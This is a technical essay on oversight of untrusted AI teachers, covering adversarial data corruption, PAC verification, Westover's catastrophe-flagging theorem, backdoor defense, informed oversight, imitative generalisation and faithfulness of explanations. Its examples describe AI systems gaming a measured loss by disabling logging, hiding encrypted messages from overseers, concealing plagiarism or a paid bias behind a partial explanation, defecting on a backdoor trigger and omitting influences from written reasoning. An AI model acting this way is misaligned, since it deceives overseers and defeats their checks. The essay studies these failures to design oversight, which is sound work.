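The proof uses two situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose there are two possible rules, which differ only on a group that makes up 10% of patients. Out of 1,100 examples, 1,000 are genuine, and about 100 of those show patients from this group with the correct label. The adversary uses the other 100 examples to show patients from the group with the opposite label, so the learner sees the group labelled each way equally often. The adversary could have produced the same mixture if the other rule had been right. The learner therefore can't tell which rule is right, and either choice could mislabel 10% of patients. A larger sample doesn't help because the proportions stay the same.

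Learners can tolerate many more mistakes when the mistakes are random than when a teacher chooses them. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with earlier work by Angluin and Laird, in which the teacher mislabels each random example with a fixed probability. For some useful classes, a learner can tolerate any such error rate below one half, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones across all inputs. Given enough examples, a careless teacher that mislabels 40% of them at random can therefore be less dangerous than a misaligned teacher that controls 10% of the data.

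A learner is more vulnerable to corrupted examples when she sees only one kind of example. Suppose the right rule is to refer patients who have every symptom on some list, drawn from 21 possible symptoms. If she sees only patients who needed a referral, she can tolerate a corrupted share of less than ε/20, where ε is the loss, so less than 0.5% for a loss of 10%. This limit shrinks as the number of possible symptoms grows, unless she also sees patients who didn't need a referral.

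The 9.1% limit applies to a learner who gives one fixed answer for each case. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, shows that a learner who may answer at random can halve the worst-case error of η/(1 − η), and earlier work had shown that no learner can do better. In the example, she would toss a coin to decide whether to refer each patient in the disputed group, and would misjudge 5% of all patients whichever rule was right. She could then tolerate a corrupted share of up to about 16.7% and still stay within a loss of 10%.

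A learner also needs many more examples as the error rate approaches the original limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, when the error rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. With ε at 0.1, reducing Δ from one percentage point to a tenth of a point raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000.

Blanc also gives a case where trusted evidence helps even though it contains no answers. The adversary looks through the whole dataset and then chooses which 10% to overwrite. The lowest worst-case error a learner can guarantee is 20% if she gives fixed answers and 15% if she randomises. It falls to 10% if she also has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled cases, because she can then adapt her method to how common each kind of case really is.

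### Using trusted examples to choose from a short list

All these limits assume that most of the data is genuine. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what a learner can do when most of the data may be false. A share s of the learner's data is a random sample from the population she cares about, and the rest can be anything.

If s is one half, no method can always find the right answer, because the false half could be a copy of the genuine half shifted by some amount. But she could narrow the possibilities to two. More generally, false data that resembles the genuine data can't move her estimate far, and false data that looks very different forms a separate cluster. A false cluster has to be about as large as the genuine one to be mistaken for it, so if a fifth of the data is genuine, there can be at most about five plausible clusters in total.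 In *list-decodable learning*, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate.

In *semi-verified learning*, the learner also gets a few carefully checked examples and uses them to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log(m) checked examples, since a good test can rule out about half of the remaining candidates, and ten halvings reduce a thousand candidates to one.

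Suppose a laboratory wants to know the average level of 10,000 substances in healthy blood. It has many records from five suppliers, only one of them honest, and the suppliers' names have been removed. It has also tested ten patients itself. If it used only those ten, its errors across the 10,000 averages would combine to about 32 times the spread of a single measurement (the square root of 10,000/10). The list of candidate answers computed from the untrusted records contains one whose combined error is only about 2.2 times that spread (1/√0.2), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Ten patients are too few to estimate the averages accurately but can be enough to pick the right candidate from the list. If the laboratory were measuring only one substance, the ten patients alone would bring the error down to about a third of the spread, and it wouldn't need the suppliers' records.

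The trusted examples can't improve on the best answer in the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough lists, so learners who chose from them still had large errors. It was still unknown how best to combine a little trusted data with a lot of doubtful data.

This method tolerates a pool of records that is 80% hostile, whereas the doctor who clipped an AI's reports had to ignore it unless it was more likely aligned than not. These limits aren't directly comparable, because s is a share of the data and the doctor's α was the probability that her only teacher was aligned. Five suppliers meet the condition if one is honest, but not if all five are copies of one misaligned system, because then none of the data is genuine. A supplier who sends true but hand-picked records doesn't count as honest either, because those records aren't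 a random sample.

### Making the teacher prove its claim

A learner with only one teacher can question that teacher. In the model that Goldwasser and colleagues call *PAC verification*, the teacher is a "prover" and the learner a "verifier". In the simplest version, both can draw random labelled examples from the same source, but the goal is for the learner to draw far fewer. The teacher usually begins by proposing a rule. The two then exchange messages, after which the learner either adopts a rule or rejects the exchange.

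*Completeness* means that if the teacher follows the protocol, the learner very probably adopts a rule whose loss is within ε of the best in the class. *Soundness* means that with any other teacher, even one with unlimited computing power, the learner very probably either rejects or still adopts a good rule. A misaligned teacher can therefore waste the learner's time and leave her without a rule, but it is unlikely to get her to adopt a bad one.

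Cryptographers can already prove that a company ran a computation as promised. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why this isn't enough for a customer buying a model. The company may have run the training program faithfully on skewed data, or the program may have produced a poor result.

The trainee's check with 44 patients is a protocol of this kind for classes that contain a perfect rule. Checking is harder when even the best rule makes mistakes. In his lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a buyer who tests a seller's model and measures 80% accuracy. That might be the best achievable, or a competitor's model might reach 95%. The buyer can measure the model's loss with a few examples, but she also needs to know how well other rules would have done.

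A teacher can prove that no alternative to its proposal would have a loss below a certain level, using what Goldwasser and colleagues call a *certificate of loss*. Suppose it proposes referring patients who score above 0.5, and the trainee finds that this rule misjudges 16% of patients. The teacher points out that 8% of all patients score below 0.5 but needed a referral, and another 8% score above 0.5 but didn't. A lower threshold would still refer everyone in the second group, and a higher one would still miss everyone in the first. Every threshold therefore misjudges at least 8% of patients, so the proposed one has at most twice the lowest possible loss. The trainee can check the two shares with a modest number of trusted cases.

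With 10,000 diagnoses, the teacher has to send 10,000 certificates. Checking them one by one would take at least one case for each diagnosis, but the learner can test them all together by counting pairs of errors with the same diagnosis. Suppose the teacher claims that the errors are spread evenly over the diagnoses. In a sample of 300 errors, the learner should then find about 4.5 such pairs. If the errors are spread evenly over only half of the diagnoses, she should find about nine. A somewhat larger sample would separate the two cases reliably. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, she needs only on the order of √d examples for d diagnoses. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows more generally that PAC verification is nearly equivalent to a form of this test in a model where an honest teacher knows exactly how the inputs are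 distributed.

For these multiple thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the learner can use roughly √d examples to verify that a rule's loss is within a factor of two of the best possible. Learning a rule to within the same factor takes roughly d examples. For d = 10,000, that is about 100 examples for verifying and 10,000 for learning, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The saving comes from the teacher's certificates, since estimating the best possible loss without them would also take about d examples. No class allows a larger saving, because when no rule is perfect the learner always needs at least on the order of √d random examples.

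Checking a rule sometimes takes about as many examples as learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every rule clears exactly half of all possible cases, and then suppose that every case needs a referral. The best rule is then the one that clears the half that occurs least often. To confirm that a proposed rule is close to the best, the learner has to find out which cases are common, and this is the step that requires so many examples.

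In another of their protocols, the learner needs only a weaker kind of evidence, random examples. Researchers believe that learning from random examples alone is computationally infeasible for a broad family of functions that includes decision trees, but easy for a learner who can choose her own questions. Here only the teacher can ask such questions, so the learner sends it a list to ask for her. She arranges the list so that she already knows the answers to a random subset from her own examples, and the teacher can't tell which ones she knows. If she knows one answer in ten, a teacher that lies on 50 of those questions escapes detection about 0.5% of the time, while a teacher that lies only once escapes 90% of the time. The check therefore protects her only when a single wrong answer can't do much damage.

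### Catching one catastrophic answer

Random tests share this weakness. A rule that is wrong about only one person would almost certainly pass a test on the trainee's 44 patients. In *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, Westover proves a theorem about catching this kind of error.

In Westover's game, a trusted source g gives a yes-or-no answer to any n-bit question. The source might be a human expert, or people working slowly with AI tools they trust. A possibly hostile AI with unlimited computing power gives the learner a model f that is supposed to copy g. A wrong answer to one randomly chosen question, x*, would be a catastrophe, and the learner doesn't know which question it is. His example is whether a nuclear weapon made with kryptonite instead of plutonium would ignite the atmosphere.

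Before deployment, the learner can query g, inspect f and question the AI. After deployment, she can no longer consult g and must either accept or flag each of f's answers. To win, she must flag x* whenever f gets it wrong. She must also flag at most 1% of questions if f is a perfect copy of g and the AI has been honest throughout, which prevents her from winning by flagging everything. Westover proves that she can win with a probability above 98% if n is large enough, g can be described in n² bits, and she can run any function with a description of that length in a reasonable time.

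She first asks g n³ random questions. Of the 2^(n²) functions that g could be, B is the set of those that would have given the same answers to all her questions. A function that disagrees with g on at least 1/n of all questions has a chance of only about e^(−n²) of being in B. This chance is so small that, even with 2^(n²) candidates, B probably contains only functions that agree with g on more than 1 − 1/n of all questions.

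B may have too many members for the learner to list, so she asks the AI how many there are and makes it prove the number. A theorem in computer science, IP = PSPACE, guarantees that such a proof exists for any count a computer could make with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Roughly, she makes the AI break its total into smaller claims, follows up a randomly chosen one at each stage, and ends with a value she can compute herself. If the AI's total is wrong, the value it claims at the end will almost always be wrong too.

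Once she has deployed f, for every incoming question x she asks the AI whether more than 99% of the functions in B give the same answer to x as f. If the AI says no, or fails to prove that they do, she flags x.

The AI proves a yes answer with a method by Goldwasser and Sipser. The learner sorts all possible functions at random into about as many bins as B has members, picks one bin, and asks the AI to show her a function from it that belongs to B and agrees with f on x. She can easily check any function it shows her. If 99% of B agrees with f on x, about half of the bins or more contain such a function. If less than 1% of B agrees, at most 1% of the bins do, so she can tell the two cases apart after a few repetitions. She needed the size of B first because an AI that understated it could make a few functions look like nearly all of B.

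With made-up percentages, the rule works like this:

| Question | Share of B that agrees with f | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, f is right | 99.7% | Accept |
| Question that divides B, f is right | 90% | Flag (a false alarm) |
| x*, f is wrong | 0.4% | Flag |

Since the members of B rarely disagree with g, at least 99% of them give g's answer on most questions. x* was chosen at random, so it is very probably one of those questions. If it is, and f disagrees with g on x*, then at most 1% of B agrees with f, because there are only two possible answers. The AI then can't prove that 99% of B agrees with f, so the learner flags the answer without having to find the error in f or work out which function g is.

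Westover lists what would have to change before anyone could use this. x* is placed at random, but a hostile AI would choose where to put it. Nearly all of B may be wrong on up to about 1/n of the questions, and the AI could put its error on one of these without the learner noticing. The learner also still needs the AI for every question after deployment. To count B, the learner goes through all 2^(n²) descriptions, which even at n = 20 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Westover leaves open the case of several catastrophic questions, which he thinks may be easy.

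The theorem assumes that g has a short description. Westover concedes that human values as a whole may be very complicated, but thinks "act acceptably" might be a simple enough standard. He responds to the worry that a hostile AI could refuse to build f by arguing that training should weed out systems that perform poorly too often. He is more concerned about a copy with a single hidden flaw.

The method also needs a lot of trusted evidence. The current proof shows that fewer than 100/n of questions are false alarms, so n has to be about 10,000 to guarantee a rate below 1%. The learner would then have to ask g n³ questions, which is a trillion. In principle, the answers to those questions already determine g on nearly every other question, but she lacks the computing power to work it out. The teacher in Westover's scheme therefore supplies computation, whereas in PAC verification it reduces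 the number of trusted examples the learner needs.

Westover adapts his game from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which studies a learner without an AI helper. An attacker alters a function so that its answer changes on a randomly chosen "trigger" input, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could make the two cases look the same. A defender with unlimited computing power wins reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d, by repeatedly predicting the right answer from other examples and taking a majority vote. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no defence with realistic computing power works for all functions that a reasonably small circuit can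 compute. Westover's theorem covers such circuits up to a fixed size. The games differ in other ways, since his learner can query g, but the comparison suggests how much an untrusted AI's computing power could help her.

In both games, the defender judges each input as it arrives. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* compares the trigger to an input on which a previously well-behaved AI defects. A defender who can recognise that input when it arrives doesn't have to search for it beforehand.

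### When there is no cheap check

The main objection to this approach is that many things worth teaching are hard to check. The trainee can look up whether a past patient needed a specialist, but not whether a new treatment will prevent heart disease in thirty years or whether a hospital's research plan is better than the ones it rejected. The class that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed shows that checking can be as hard as learning even when the answers are available.

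Each trusted check can take a lot of time and effort if the learner needs only a few. If a panel of specialists spent a day on each patient, 44 trusted answers would take 44 days, and 100,000 would take more than 270 years. A few very careful judgements can therefore test a rule that would take far too long to learn from such judgements.

For future research, *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) suggests combining incentives with disguised challenges. The learner would have trusted samples in only some rounds and would disguise her challenges so that the teacher couldn't tell which rounds those were. Incentives matter in cases like that of the misaligned adviser that gave 99 good answers and one disastrous one. A user who checks one answer in twenty has only a 5% chance of catching the disastrous one. A teacher that weighs gains against losses is therefore deterred only if it would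 lose more than 19 times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. An AI system that could get everything it wants from a single betrayal may not have that much to lose.

Another response is to train the teacher to produce work that is easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) defines solutions as checkable if a weaker model accepts correct ones from a helpful teacher and rejects incorrect ones from an adversary. This training can make checking easier when correct answers are available to train on. But the definition covers only adversaries of the same model class as the helpful teacher, so it gives no guarantee against a more capable one.

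A learner could also try to learn the check itself. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) analyses how many problems with correct worked solutions a learner needs in order to learn a checker for step-by-step reasoning. If a problem can have any number of correct solutions, the bound on that number of problems grows in proportion to the number of candidate checkers, so a million candidates could require millions of solved problems, and the learner would also need to trust those solutions.

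All of these replies require someone who can establish some right answers without the teacher. If the only people who can judge a research plan learned the field from the AI system that proposed it, their verdicts aren't trusted evidence. A learner who used those verdicts as her 44 test cases would be checking the teacher's work against what the teacher had taught.

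## Judging a teacher by what the user comes to understand

A user who can't look up the right answer can still ask the teacher for its reasons. If she understands them well enough to reach the decision herself, she doesn't have to take the suggestion on trust. So some AI safety researchers came to think that a good score for a teacher's suggestions is not enough unless the person giving the score knows what the teacher knows.

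### A score from someone who knows less

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls this the problem of *informed oversight*. In *Informed oversight* (2016), jessicat describes an agent A (here, the teacher) that proposes an output y, and an overseer B (here, the user) who gives it a reward B(y). Training pushes A towards outputs that get more reward, so B wants the reward to match U(y), the output's real value to her. This works if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't foresee any error in it. If A can foresee an error, it can get more reward by exploiting it.

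Suppose a hospital has an AI system configure its computer network and measures the loss as the number of successful attacks logged each month. Attackers make 100 attempts a month. One configuration stops 95 of them and logs the five that get through. Another stops only 40, but it also turns off logging on the machines where the other 60 get in. The measured losses are 5 for the first and 0 for the second, but the true losses are 5 and 60. Training on the measured loss selects the second configuration because it scores better, even if the system has no wish to harm the hospital. More months of data wouldn't help, because every month's log has the same gap.

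An overseer who is more intelligent than the system can have the same trouble. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a novel-writing system less intelligent than its judge. The system could copy an obscure book and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who put the two books side by side would see the copying, but the judge doesn't know which book to compare it with. In another example, a system draws pictures of cats and hides messages in the least significant bits of the image, which would otherwise be random noise. If it encrypts the messages so that only the recipient can read them, the overseer can't tell them from noise, however intelligent she is.

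jessicat describes a sudoku puzzle with many solutions, where A finds one and gives B only part of it. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions differ from A's, so she can't tell whether A's part belongs to a complete solution. If A also gave her the missing squares, she could easily check the whole grid.

Christiano suggested training A to produce a report along with each action. Taylor and colleagues note that, for the novel, the report could list the works the novel copies from or refers to. The report would have to be as informative as possible, even when this lowered the novel's score. They doubt that anyone knows what such a report should contain in general, since one designed to reveal plagiarism and hidden messages might not reveal a third offence nobody had thought of.

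The obvious way to train for this is to reward A for the sum of two scores, one for the action and one for how informative the report is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the action's score. Suppose the overseer would give a copied novel 9 points if she didn't know it was copied and 2 if she did, and would give an original novel 4. An informative report earns another 4. A then gets 6 for copying and admitting it, 8 for writing an original novel and reporting honestly, and 9 for copying without admitting it. Doubling the reward for the report raises honest original work to 12, which makes it the best option as long as the overseer can recognise an uninformative report and withhold the reward. But a list of sources with one missing looks complete to her, so the undisclosed copy could get the full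 8 points for its report and 17 in total.

B could instead refuse anything she doesn't understand. Christiano describes the drawback in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it and permanently give up many things the system could do for them. Approving it because similar designs worked before brings back the hospital's problem, since those designs may have done damage that nobody noticed.

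To avoid this choice, an overseer has to know the facts that A's suggestion depends on, but she doesn't have to follow every step of A's computation. Christiano gives linear regression as a case where this is easy. A computer fits the line far faster than a person could, but the fit probably doesn't depend on anything about the data that she doesn't know. A large neural network is harder to oversee because it may have learned thousands of regularities from its training data that no person has noticed or put into words.

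### Turning what a system has learned into something people can use

*Imitative generalisation* is a proposal for getting those regularities out of the data in a form that people can use. Christiano came up with it, and Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, wrote a simplified account. The method doesn't ask a trained network to explain itself. It searches for a text, z, that would help people make the predictions themselves:

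> Choose z to maximise log Prior(z) + the sum of log P(y given x and z) over all known cases (x, y).

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the text z before they look at the data. P(y given x and z) is the probability people would give to the label y for case x if they took everything in z as true. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the best z is the one a person would consider most probable if she could study all the data and update by Bayes' rule.

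In Barnes's dog-breed example, the people labelling the photos know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have labelled photos in which every husky happens to be on snow, and they want to label new photos in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network might learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky. Suppose there are 100 labelled photos and we compare three candidate texts, using made-up probabilities and natural logarithms.

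| Text z | Prior(z) | Probability people give each correct label | Log prior | Sum over 100 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a husky if the lower half of the photo is white" | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.97 | −13.8 | −3.0 | −16.9 |
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | −6.9 | −5.1 | −12.0 |
| No text at all | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −69.3 | −69.3 |

The second text wins even though it fits the known photos slightly less well, because people know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the ground under it. They then use that text to label a random sample of the new photos, and a model trained on those labels classifies the rest. The model doesn't have to generalize between snow and grass, because people have already labeled examples of the new kind of photo.

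Human judgement has only a limited influence on this result, because the sum grows with the number of photos while the prior counts only once. With the numbers in the table, the rule about white pixels overtakes the description of the dog after about 330 photos. A more detailed description might fit better and overtake the rule, but somebody or something has to find it. Critics of the proposal also object that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple statements, which is why they need science. Defenders reply that people could compare pairs of texts instead of naming probabilities, get help from AI systems, and adopt a neural network's assumptions where those seemed better than their own.

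Imitative generalisation has one clear advantage over an explanation written after the fact. A network that predicts the breed and then writes a paragraph about its reasons can predict from the snow but write about the fur. Penalising explanations that sound suspicious would only make it write more convincingly about fur. With imitative generalisation, people make the new predictions from z, so a text that left out the useful information would produce bad predictions on the known data and would not be selected in the search.

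The method has trouble when z is too large to read. A text containing everything a large network had learned might fill more than a library, and much of it would be hard to put into words. For example, a blind person sorting photos by written instructions would need rules for calculating edges from individual pixels. Barnes therefore considers letting z be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as ears, tails or fur. But the notes can be wrong, and the annotated network predicts the known photos just as well if the part that detects snow is labelled "husky". A person could catch this error by noticing that the "husky" part takes no input from the parts that detect ears or fur, but only if she can follow the network's structure well enough.

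Christiano originally hoped that people could use a huge z without reading it. Two AI systems would debate what it implied about a case, and each would quote the few passages that mattered. He has since become less optimistic about representing z as text, and thinks it would have to look much like the weights of a neural network to compete with ordinary training. Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

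A false z can also be selected because readers find it persuasive. Suppose every husky in the labelled photos has blue eyes, and a text includes the false claim that a dog with brown eyes is never a husky. The claim doesn't change any prediction on the labelled photos, so only readers' sense of plausibility counts against it. People who know little about dogs may well accept it and then mislabel every brown-eyed husky in the new set. Searching through more texts makes this worse. If readers would wrongly accept one false text in a million, a search through a billion texts will find about a thousand that they would accept. The method is therefore limited by how well people can spot a false explanation.

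Even a perfect z leaves the risk of rare errors, because a model still has to imitate the people who use z. One commenter on the proposal imagined training this model on N human answers and then using it to answer 10N questions. If the model gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) on each question, it has about a 90% chance of giving none during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the proposal guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

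### Scoring explanations by what they teach

To compare explanations, researchers need a way to measure understanding. One common measure is *simulatability*, which is how well someone who has seen a model's explanations can predict what the model will do. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, illustrate it with university admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, and tries to predict its future decisions. If the committee also explains its past decisions, her predictions should improve, and the size of the improvement is what the explanations are worth:

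> value of the explanations = accuracy of a student taught with them − accuracy of a student taught without them

Accuracy is the share of new cases on which the student gives the same answer as the teacher. An explanation such as "we received far too many applications" scores nothing, because it doesn't help anyone predict the next decision.

Pruthi and colleagues insist that the student see explanations only while learning, because an explanation can give away the answer without explaining anything. A program that judges film reviews could highlight the first word of every review it considers negative and the second word of every review it considers positive. A student who saw the highlights during the test would predict the program's judgments perfectly without understanding how it makes them.

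The measure was first tried with human teachers, who had judged film reviews and marked the passages that supported their verdicts. The student was BERT-base, a language model. One method pushed the student's attention towards the marked passages, and another trained the student to predict the passages as well as the verdict.

| Reviews the student learned from | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
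| Verdicts only | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Verdicts, and predicting the passages | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Verdicts, with attention pushed to the passages | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

The student did as well after 600 reviews when its attention was on the right passages as it did after 1,200 reviews without explanations. Learning to predict the passages made almost no difference at 600 reviews. The score therefore depends on the student and how it learns, as well as on the explanation, and Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student.

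A teacher can also improve its explanations by training on this score. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) does this with explanations that weight each part of an input by its importance. The weights come from the model's *attention heads*, components that determine which parts of the input affect which others. A large model has hundreds of heads, and the explainer learns how much to count each one. At every step, the student trains on the teacher's answers and explanations, after which the explainer adjusts its settings to reduce the student's errors on cases without explanations. This is Zhu's machine teaching problem, except that the teacher chooses explanations instead of examples and the student is meant to learn the teacher's own behaviour.

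Fernandes and colleagues tested the method on classifying texts, classifying images and rating the quality of translations. Students predicted the teacher better when they learned from the trained explanations than from standard ones. The trained explanations were also closer to the reasons people would give, although the training didn't aim for this. This is some evidence against the worry that an explainer trained on a machine student would develop a private code that is useless to people.

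Experiments with people have been less encouraging. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit a text, see how a model's prediction changed, and read an explanation of each prediction. When they later had to predict the model's answers to new texts, they did only slightly better than guessing, and the explanations didn't help. This was true even of linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which many researchers consider easy to understand. Pruthi and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might do worse than machine students. An earlier study gave people only 16 or 32 examples to learn from, while a machine can learn from thousands. People also have their own opinions about the right answer, which interfere with predicting the model's answer.

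Researchers still use machine students to stand in for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies this by citing earlier work that found a positive correlation between simulatability and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. But its student also receives explanations during the test, a practice Pruthi and colleagues had warned against. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared two ways of scoring explanations of a question-answering model. In one, a judge assessed how well the explanations supported predictions. In the other, a smaller student model learned from the explanations and then predicted the original model's answers to altered questions. For explanations that filled a fixed template with the most important words, the two scores agreed only weakly or even moved in opposite directions. An explanation may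 help a reader while she has it in front of her without teaching her anything she can use later.

Simulatability also differs from the learner's loss because it measures how well the student predicts the teacher's answers, whether or not they are correct. This makes it useful to a user deciding when to rely on a teacher, because someone who can predict the teacher's mistakes can overrule it in time. It is much less useful for a student who goes on to act as the teacher would, since a perfect score then means copying all of the teacher's faults.

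### Teaching grandmasters what a chess engine knows

Chess is one of the few settings where researchers can test whether a machine can teach people something no person knew before. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They looked for concepts, which they represented as patterns in the program's internal activity that influenced its choice of moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another network could learn. *Teaching Teachers How to Teach*, a 2025 blog post, calls the second property teachability. To test for it, a student network trains on material generated by the teacher, and the concept passes if the student learns it.

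Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. They saw only the program's moves and calculations, with no written explanation, and had to work out the idea behind them.

With only four players, some of the improvement could be due to chance or practice. *Teaching Teachers How to Teach* mentions that one participant later won the world championship, but a player that strong might have won it anyway. The study also counted a solution as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, so it measured agreement with the teacher. This is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero's results against other strong players are independent evidence that its moves are good. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI system that recommends research plans or economic policies.

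It is also hard to find other subjects where the experiment would work. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a short post by a researcher who wants to use models to teach people, describes the main obstacle as a shortage of tasks on which AI outperforms people, and lists chess as one of the few obvious candidates. The shortage has eased as models have improved. The post also reports that current methods of interpreting models were not very useful for helping people and AI systems work together on a task.

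*Teaching Teachers How to Teach* proposes a more general method that doesn't depend on finding concepts inside a network. A teacher model writes several explanations of something it has learned. A student model reads each one and answers questions on the subject, a grader marks the answers, and the teacher is trained to write explanations that raise the marks. This would reward the teacher directly for what its student can do afterwards. However, the grader needs the right answers, and the teacher isn't rewarded for being truthful about anything the questions don't cover.

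*Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should actively help people understand it. Traditional interpretability research examines a model's internal parts. In *agentic interpretability*, a person has a long conversation with the model, which builds up a picture of what she knows and adapts its explanations to her, as a good tutor would. She forms a better picture of how the model works. Kim and colleagues hope that people could learn superhuman concepts this way. They accept that the method gives a less complete account of the model than direct inspection does, and they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work where the model might be deceptive. A deceptive model could use its picture of the user to predict what she is likely to miss.

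### Explanations that teach well but misdescribe the teacher

An explanation can teach a subject well and still misdescribe how the teacher reached its answer, which is the central objection to judging a teacher by its explanations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example, found by tracing the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation would teach a user to add correctly but leave them with a false belief about how the model adds.

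This matters little if the user only wants to learn addition, but it matters a great deal if she uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the next answer. Suppose an AI system refers every patient with a risk score above 0.5, and also refers every patient of one insurer that pays it a fee. That insurer's patients make up 1% of the total, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The system explains that it refers patients who score above 0.5. A nurse who believes this will predict its decisions correctly 99.5% of the time, because half of the insurer's patients score above 0.5 anyway. If she could predict 90% of the decisions without an explanation, this one raises her accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. The full truth would add only another half point, but it would also show her that the system refers some patients for a fee, which is the reason she shouldn't trust it.

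Models that write out their reasoning before they answer leave out influences of this kind fairly often. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are well over a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. But the experiment shows that a written chain of reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer.

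Explanations that highlight important words have a similar problem. Pruthi and colleagues applied several standard methods to the same classifier of film reviews and compared the top 10% of words ranked by each method. Two random selections of that size would share 10% of their words. Most pairs of methods shared between 11% and 30%, and the closest pair shared 49%. Rankings that differ this much for the same model can't all accurately show which words mattered to it.

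A user can test an explanation by changing the facts it cites. If the explanation cites the risk score, the nurse can submit the same patient with a score of 0.4 and then 0.6. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* similarly asks students to predict a model's answers to altered questions. These tests are good at exposing a stated reason that has no effect, but much worse at finding an unstated reason that does. The nurse would have to think of changing the patient's insurer, or discover its effect by chance. If she picked 44 patients at random and compared each decision with the stated rule, she would have only about a 20% chance of coming across one of the insurer's patients with a score below 0.5.

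Another reply is to have the user decide from the explanation alone, instead of asking the teacher how it decided. If the nurse applies the stated rule herself, she refers only the patients who score above 0.5, and the insurer's fee has no effect on her. Imitative generalisation uses the same idea by having people make the new predictions from z. The system's hidden reasons then can't affect individual decisions, although they can still affect which explanation it offers. If it says the threshold is 0.4 when the right one is 0.5, the nurse will follow the false rule and refer too many patients. To catch the error, she again needs some cases where she knows the right answer without asking the teacher.

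## Learning more than an unreliable teacher knows

A learner that already knows a lot can sometimes avoid repeating its teacher's mistakes and reach a lower loss than the teacher. In research on this, the learner is usually an AI system, and its unreliable teachers are people who label or rate work that the system may do better than they can. How much the system can outperform them depends heavily on where they make mistakes, as well as on how many they make.

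Suppose a system learns from nurses' labels which patients to refer. There are 1,000 kinds of patient, each with 21 labels. A fifth of the 21,000 labels are false, and the system adopts the majority label for each kind.

| Where the false labels fall | Kinds of patient the system gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently: every label has a 20% chance of being false | about 1 |
| Systematically: the nurses always misjudge the same 200 kinds | 200 |
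| By choice: a misaligned teacher puts 11 false labels on as many kinds as it can | 381 |

With independent errors, the system gets a kind wrong only if at least 11 of its 21 labels are false. This happens about 0.1% of the time, even though the nurses are wrong 20% of the time. With systematic errors, all the labels for each kind agree, so the system learns the nurses' mistakes, and more labels would only reinforce them. A misaligned teacher does the most damage because it can pick the kinds where a wrong referral suits it best and give only the 11 false labels needed to flip each one. More data of the same sort doesn't help here either, as with the malicious errors that Kearns and Li studied.

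A system that only counts labels can't correct the 200 systematic mistakes. It needs some knowledge that didn't come from the nurses.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

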